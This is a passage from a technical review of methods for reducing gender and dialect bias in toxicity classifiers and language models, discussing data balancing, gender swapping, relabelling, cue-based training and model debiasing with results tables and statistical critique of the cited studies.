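Most recent research on this question concerns language models, and its results conflict. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) found that reducing gender stereotypes inside three models coincided with fairer decisions in most settings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no reliable link between class associations and decisions in eight models. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) introduces a score that closely tracks what models write, but mostly for words unrelated to social groups. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) relates bias scores for models of images and text to their general performance, not to gaps between groups.

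*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings to the use of different metrics for the model and for its decisions, much as Katô and Miyao did for static vectors. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of a system's output on ten leading models, and the tests disagreed about which models were more biased. A developer who follows the advice to test the finished system still has to choose a measure that fits the harm in question, such as the share of abusive comments about women that a filter misses.

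## Other places to intervene: training data, labels and language models

A classifier also learns from the labelled comments, so developers can try to reduce bias by changing the comments, correcting the labels or altering how the classifier learns from them. Many developers have also replaced static vectors with a pretrained language model, which makes gender information harder to remove.

### Balancing the comments

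Suppose 200 training comments mention women and 60 of them (30%) are toxic, compared with 10% of all other comments. Adding 400 harmless comments about women lowers their toxicity rate to 60 in 600, or 10%, so the word "woman" alone no longer helps to predict the label. Dixon and colleagues similarly rebalanced their Wikipedia comments for a list of identity terms. The classifier can still learn an unintended pattern if the new comments differ in style from the old ones. For example, if the new comments all come from encyclopaedia articles, it may learn that formal prose about women is harmless and keep flagging casual remarks.

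Gender swapping balances the data without collecting new text, and it greatly reduced the error gaps in Park and colleagues' classifiers. However, a program can swap only the words on its list, and the results may be unnatural. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, 2023) gives an example in which "sir" became "mademoiselle".

The original label may not fit the gender-swapped comment either. "Women belong in the kitchen" is plainly sexist and "Men belong in the kitchen" may be a joke about it, but copying the label treats the two as equally offensive.

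### Training around known cues

A developer can also leave the comments as they are and try to stop the classifier from relying on certain words. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this on a standard collection of 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. Their classifier was RoBERTa-large, a transformer that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled tweets.

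The first method, LMixin, trains two models together. A simple model takes only the suspect cues as input, such as the number of swear words, and a full model takes the whole tweet. Training combines their predictions, which reduces the pressure on the full model to learn what the simple one already contributes. The developer discards the simple model after training.

The second method filters the data and trains on only a third of the tweets. One version, DataMaps, sorts the tweets by how confidently a classifier predicts the correct label during training. Another, AFLite, repeatedly discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, because those tweets may contain an obvious cue to the label.

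The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the share of harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flagged, first among tweets with descriptive identity terms such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim", then among tweets with swear words.

| Training | Accuracy | Identity terms | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| LMixin, swear words as cues | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
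| LMixin, all suspect words as cues | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest tweets | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| Easiest tweets | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% |

LMixin cut the false positives for swear words by about a third, but accuracy fell by roughly four points and the classifier did slightly worse on harmless tweets with identity terms. Training on the hardest tweets improved results on these harmless tweets without lowering accuracy.

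Training on the easiest tweets did too, even though identity terms were more strongly associated with toxicity in that subset than in the full data. A weaker association in the training data therefore does not guarantee a less biased classifier. Training on the easiest tweets also lowered the classifier's F1 score on tweets with identity terms from 89.8 to 86.8.

Zhou and colleagues also report false positive rates for slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups, but these figures are weak evidence. Rates such as 85.71% and 71.43% imply that the test set contained only about 14 harmless tweets containing such words.

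### Correcting the labels

When Zhou and colleagues read some of the test tweets, they found many labelling errors, so they tried correcting labels. They did this for dialect because toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English. They assumed that a tweet in this dialect and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label.

Researchers gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and used it to rewrite tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled the original toxic but a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, the researchers changed the original's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in African American English, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

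They then measured the classifiers' false positive rate on tweets in African American English and the share of tweets flagged in a separate collection from users who had stated their race.

| Training | False positives, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| LMixin, dialect as cue | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
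| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hardest tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Correcting the labels reduced the difference between Black and white authors by about a third, more than any other method, and lowered the overall F1 score by only 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling biased data works better than debiasing a model trained on it. The results support this for dialect, though on false positives relabelling beat training on the hardest tweets by only one point.

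Both measures have weaknesses. The test tweets kept their original labels, which probably contain the same bias, so a harmless tweet that annotators marked as toxic could not count as a false positive. The comparison by race needs no labels, but it assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets. Zhou and colleagues strongly warn against using GPT-3 translations this way in a real system, and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

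The method does not apply directly to gender. A translation should keep the meaning of a tweet, but replacing "women" with "men" changes whom it is about. Developers could still use gender swapping to find labels worth checking. If a classifier flags a comment about women but not its male version, a person could review the original label. This would take much less work than relabelling everything.

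### Keeping the useful part of a cue

In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for an alternative to balancing and relabelling, partly because human annotation is expensive. They also argue that many debiasing methods throw away useful information. In the tweets that Zhou and colleagues used, 76% of the 320 containing "black" are toxic, as are about 95% of those containing a common swear word, so a classifier that ignores such words will miss some abuse.

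The method uses three scores for each comment, based on the whole sentence, the suspect words alone, and the two together. When the classifier judges a new comment, it subtracts the effect the suspect words would have without context. In a simplified example, a harmless comment containing the word "female" scores 1.2 and an abusive one scores 3.0, and the word alone accounts for 1.0 of each. With a threshold of 1, the classifier would flag both. After subtraction they score 0.2 and 2.0, so it flags only the abusive one.

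Lu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and fairer than earlier methods, including LMixin and the data filters. Their fairness measure groups all descriptive identity terms together, so it does not show how the method affects comments about women.

### Why language models are harder to debias

A static embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence, so one subtraction changes it everywhere. A transformer also starts with a table of word vectors, but each layer then recalculates a word's vector using the other words in the sentence.

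Suppose the first coordinate of a word vector measures gender, with female positive, and the second measures care. "Nurse" starts at (0, 1), which is gender-neutral, and "she" starts at (1, 0). If a layer combines 80% of the vector for "nurse" with 20% of the vector for "she", the new vector for "nurse" is (0.2, 0.8), which leans female. This is correct if the sentence is about a female nurse. Neutralizing the starting word vectors therefore does not keep later vectors neutral, and removing gender from the later vectors can delete information that the sentence states.

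Fine-tuning can also undo debiasing. It can change all of the roughly 355 million weights in RoBERTa-large, so if gender helps to predict the labels, the model can relearn what debiasing removed. The same can happen with trainable static vectors. Developers can avoid this by freezing the model and erasing gender from its output, as in the LEACE experiments on biographies, but they then lose any accuracy that fine-tuning would have added.

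Jeoung and Diesner (2022) show in *What Changed?* how much fine-tuning can alter the result of debiasing. They debiased BERT by training it further on Wikipedia text with male and female words swapped, then fine-tuned it on either Jigsaw's online comments, which are labelled for toxicity, or RtGender, a collection of online responses to posts by women and men.

The two bias scores are CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence, so a neutral model scores 50. SEAT is a version of WEAT for sentences, and a score of zero is neutral. The SEAT figures below are for male and female names with career and family words.

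| Fine-tuned on | CrowS-Pairs, ordinary | CrowS-Pairs, debiased | SEAT, ordinary | SEAT, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 55.3 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Jigsaw | 51.9 | 42.4 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| RtGender | 56.1 | 47.7 | −0.27 | 1.96 |

Before fine-tuning, debiasing brought both the SEAT and CrowS-Pairs scores closer to neutral. After fine-tuning on Jigsaw, the ordinary model was closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs, while the debiased model tended to assign higher probability to sentences that went against stereotypes. After fine-tuning on RtGender, the two scores gave opposite results. The debiased model was closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs, but its SEAT score was near the maximum.

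Jeoung and Diesner also measured how much the odds of "she" against "he" change when a phrase such as "the woman" replaces an occupation. The average relative change was 2.87 in the ordinary model, 2.05 after gender swapping and 0.12 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw without debiasing. Fine-tuning reduced the change far more than gender swapping did, though part of the drop may be due to the model becoming worse at predicting words.

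The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, including the table of word vectors. This gives some reason to keep working on word vectors. But the study measured stereotypes inside the models and the overall accuracy of toxicity detection, not whether the classifiers made more errors about women than about men.

### Removing gender or balancing the data

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis did compare those errors. They fine-tuned three transformers (ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on Jigsaw comments and tested several ways of making them fairer.

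SentDebias, which extends hard debiasing to sentences, was used to remove gender before fine-tuning. It collects sentences with words such as "woman" and "man", runs them through the model, finds the main directions along which the resulting vectors vary, and removes those directions from each sentence vector.

They also changed the training comments in two ways. One method added altered copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments about each group were toxic. The other swapped identity terms so that each comment appeared with both male and female terms. The FPR gap is the difference in false positive rate between comments about women and comments about men, and the TPR gap is the difference in the share of toxic comments caught.

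| Model | Change | AUC | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | None | 0.847 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| | Gender removed | 0.840 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| | Toxic comments added | 0.816 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| | Terms swapped | 0.848 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| BERT | None | 0.830 | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| | Gender removed | 0.841 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| | Toxic comments added | 0.817 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| | Terms swapped | 0.837 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
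| RoBERTa | None | 0.851 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| | Gender removed | 0.856 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| | Toxic comments added | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| | Terms swapped | 0.873 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Swapping terms reduced the TPR gap by 72 to 86% and slightly improved the AUC in all three models. Removing gender from the model reduced the TPR gap much less in ALBERT and RoBERTa and increased it in BERT. The paper reports that BERT's FPR gap fell from 0.090 to 0.011, but 0.090 is probably a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives the starting value as 0.008. If 0.008 is right, removing gender slightly increased this gap too.

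Adding toxic comments also shrank the TPR gaps, but it lowered the AUC because the classifiers flagged too many harmless comments. Removing gender after fine-tuning brought the gaps close to zero in most cases, but the AUC fell to about 0.5 because the classifiers flagged almost everything or almost nothing.

The results for race and religion were broadly similar. Across the three models and three attributes, removing the attribute from the model improved all three fairness measures (the third is the gap in AUC) in one of the nine cases, while swapping terms did so in six. For race, however, swapping terms had mixed effects and widened RoBERTa's TPR gap from 0.011 to 0.038.

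This is good evidence that swapping terms helps more than SentDebias does, but the test favours swapping. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis built the balanced test set by swapping terms in the same way, so the classifiers trained on swapped comments had already seen the kind of sentence pairs used to test them. Apart from the doubtful figure for BERT, the FPR gaps were also about half a percentage point to begin with, and a site with such a small gap has little to gain from any method.

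To confirm the ranking, they calculated the average change in a classifier's score when a comment's gender terms are swapped. The average was 0.001 or less, even for the ordinary models. If they pooled swaps in both directions, as their description suggests, a consistent bias would mostly cancel out. For example, a classifier that gave every comment about women an extra 0.1 would show a change of 0.1 in one direction and −0.1 in the other. Averaging absolute changes would avoid this.

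### Bias scores on a balanced test set

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also report that bias scores inside the models correlate with unfair decisions if the test set is balanced, contrary to what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found for static vectors. These are the correlations between CrowS-Pairs scores and the three gaps:

| Model | FPR gap | TPR gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.466 | 0.999 | 0.233 |
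| BERT | −0.536 | 0.819 | −0.369 |
| RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.555 |

Each correlation rests on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, chance alone often produces a strong correlation. For unrelated, normally distributed scores, the probability of a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(0.9)\approx 0.29 .$$

Only one of the nine correlations exceeds about 0.997, the value needed to reach the usual 5% significance level. Two are negative, although the paper describes the relation as consistently positive. The comparison sets gender against race and religion within each model, so it doesn't test whether a model with more gender bias treats women less fairly. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of Elsafoury's doctoral research, describes the correlations in that research as mostly not significant and suggests studying causes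 instead.

Earlier results for fine-tuned transformers were also mixed. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis note that Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) found no strong evidence that bias in the model affects fairness in later tasks. Steed and colleagues (2022) found a positive correlation, but attributed it to cultural patterns in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. *Bias after Prompting* cites a 2021 paper by Xisen Jin and colleagues in which debiasing a model before fine-tuning made its later decisions fairer.

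### Evidence from large language models

The best recent evidence that debiasing a model can also reduce bias in its decisions comes from Arzaghi and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.03 and "men" 0.01, the difference divided by their sum is 0.5.

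Their method adjusts the model's weights by minimizing

$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}} .$$

The first term makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. Together they could create the opposite stereotype, so the third term penalizes the squared difference between the two probabilities. The fourth keeps the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones.

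Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to make decisions from records about credit, employment and income. In some experiments they fine-tuned the model for the task, and in others they fed its output to a separate classifier. Decisions became fairer in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, and fairness improved further when the researchers also swapped gender in the task data. They chose the final version of each classifier by accuracy alone, so the gains in fairness did not come from picking the fairest version.

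These results show that fine-tuning does not always undo debiasing. The method may have worked partly because both the questions and the decisions concerned money and work. Katô and Miyao found something similar for static vectors, where bias scores predicted coreference errors only when both involved the same occupations. For a comment filter, it would probably make more sense to reduce the association between women and insults than the one between women and unpaid loans.

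Developers can also adapt a language model without changing its weights, by writing instructions called prompts. *Bias after Prompting* tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on the WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she". The differences before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher.

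Such a correlation shows that the same occupations keep the same leaning, but the size of the leaning can still change. In the larger Llama model, the average size fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt. Prompts designed to reduce bias had inconsistent effects. One that avoided gendered words at first cut the average in the smaller Llama model from 27.8% to 5.7%, but the original pattern remained strong in Mistral and Falcon. The researchers therefore recommend making the pretrained model fairer, although they measured correlations and did not test whether this would help.

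Neither study covers moderation, and there seems to be no published test of whether debiasing a recent large language model makes it treat comments about women and men more equally. Such a test would need to measure missed abuse in particular, because the detectors that Jin, Wanner and Koya tested already tend to miss hate aimed at women, and debiasing could make this worse.

### When to debias the vectors as well

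One reason to debias static vectors is that it takes little computation, requires no labeling and leaves the training set the same size. Removing one direction from the 322,636 vectors that Zhao and colleagues released would take about 200 million multiplications if each vector has 300 numbers, which a laptop can do in about a second. Developers can also just download the finished GN-GloVe vectors. Either way, they have to retrain the classifier, because the weights it learned from the old vectors may not suit the new ones.

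Some developers also cannot change the task data. They may have a licence for a labelled collection but no money to relabel it, or work in a language with no good program for swapping gendered words. Debiased vectors at least let them reduce the stereotypes that come from the pretraining text. This could matter most when the training set is small, because the classifier then depends more on what the vectors already contain.

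Gender swapping and debiased vectors can also complement each other, as they did in Park and colleagues' experiments. Swapping handles pairs such as "he" and "she", while debiased vectors change words such as "nurse", which has no counterpart to swap. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis gained less when they added SentDebias to training on comments with both swapped terms and extra toxic examples. The TPR gap for gender fell from 0.006 to 0.005 in ALBERT and from 0.005 to 0.003 in RoBERTa, and stayed at 0.003 in BERT.

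Debiasing the vectors can also make a classifier more biased, as happened when Park and colleagues used debiased vectors without gender swapping and when Prost and colleagues tested them on the biographies. A developer with a working filter could check for this by training four versions, using ordinary and debiased vectors, each with ordinary and gender-swapped comments. Training each version about ten times would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The developer should count false positives and missed abuse separately for comments about women and comments about men, on real comments as well as templates.
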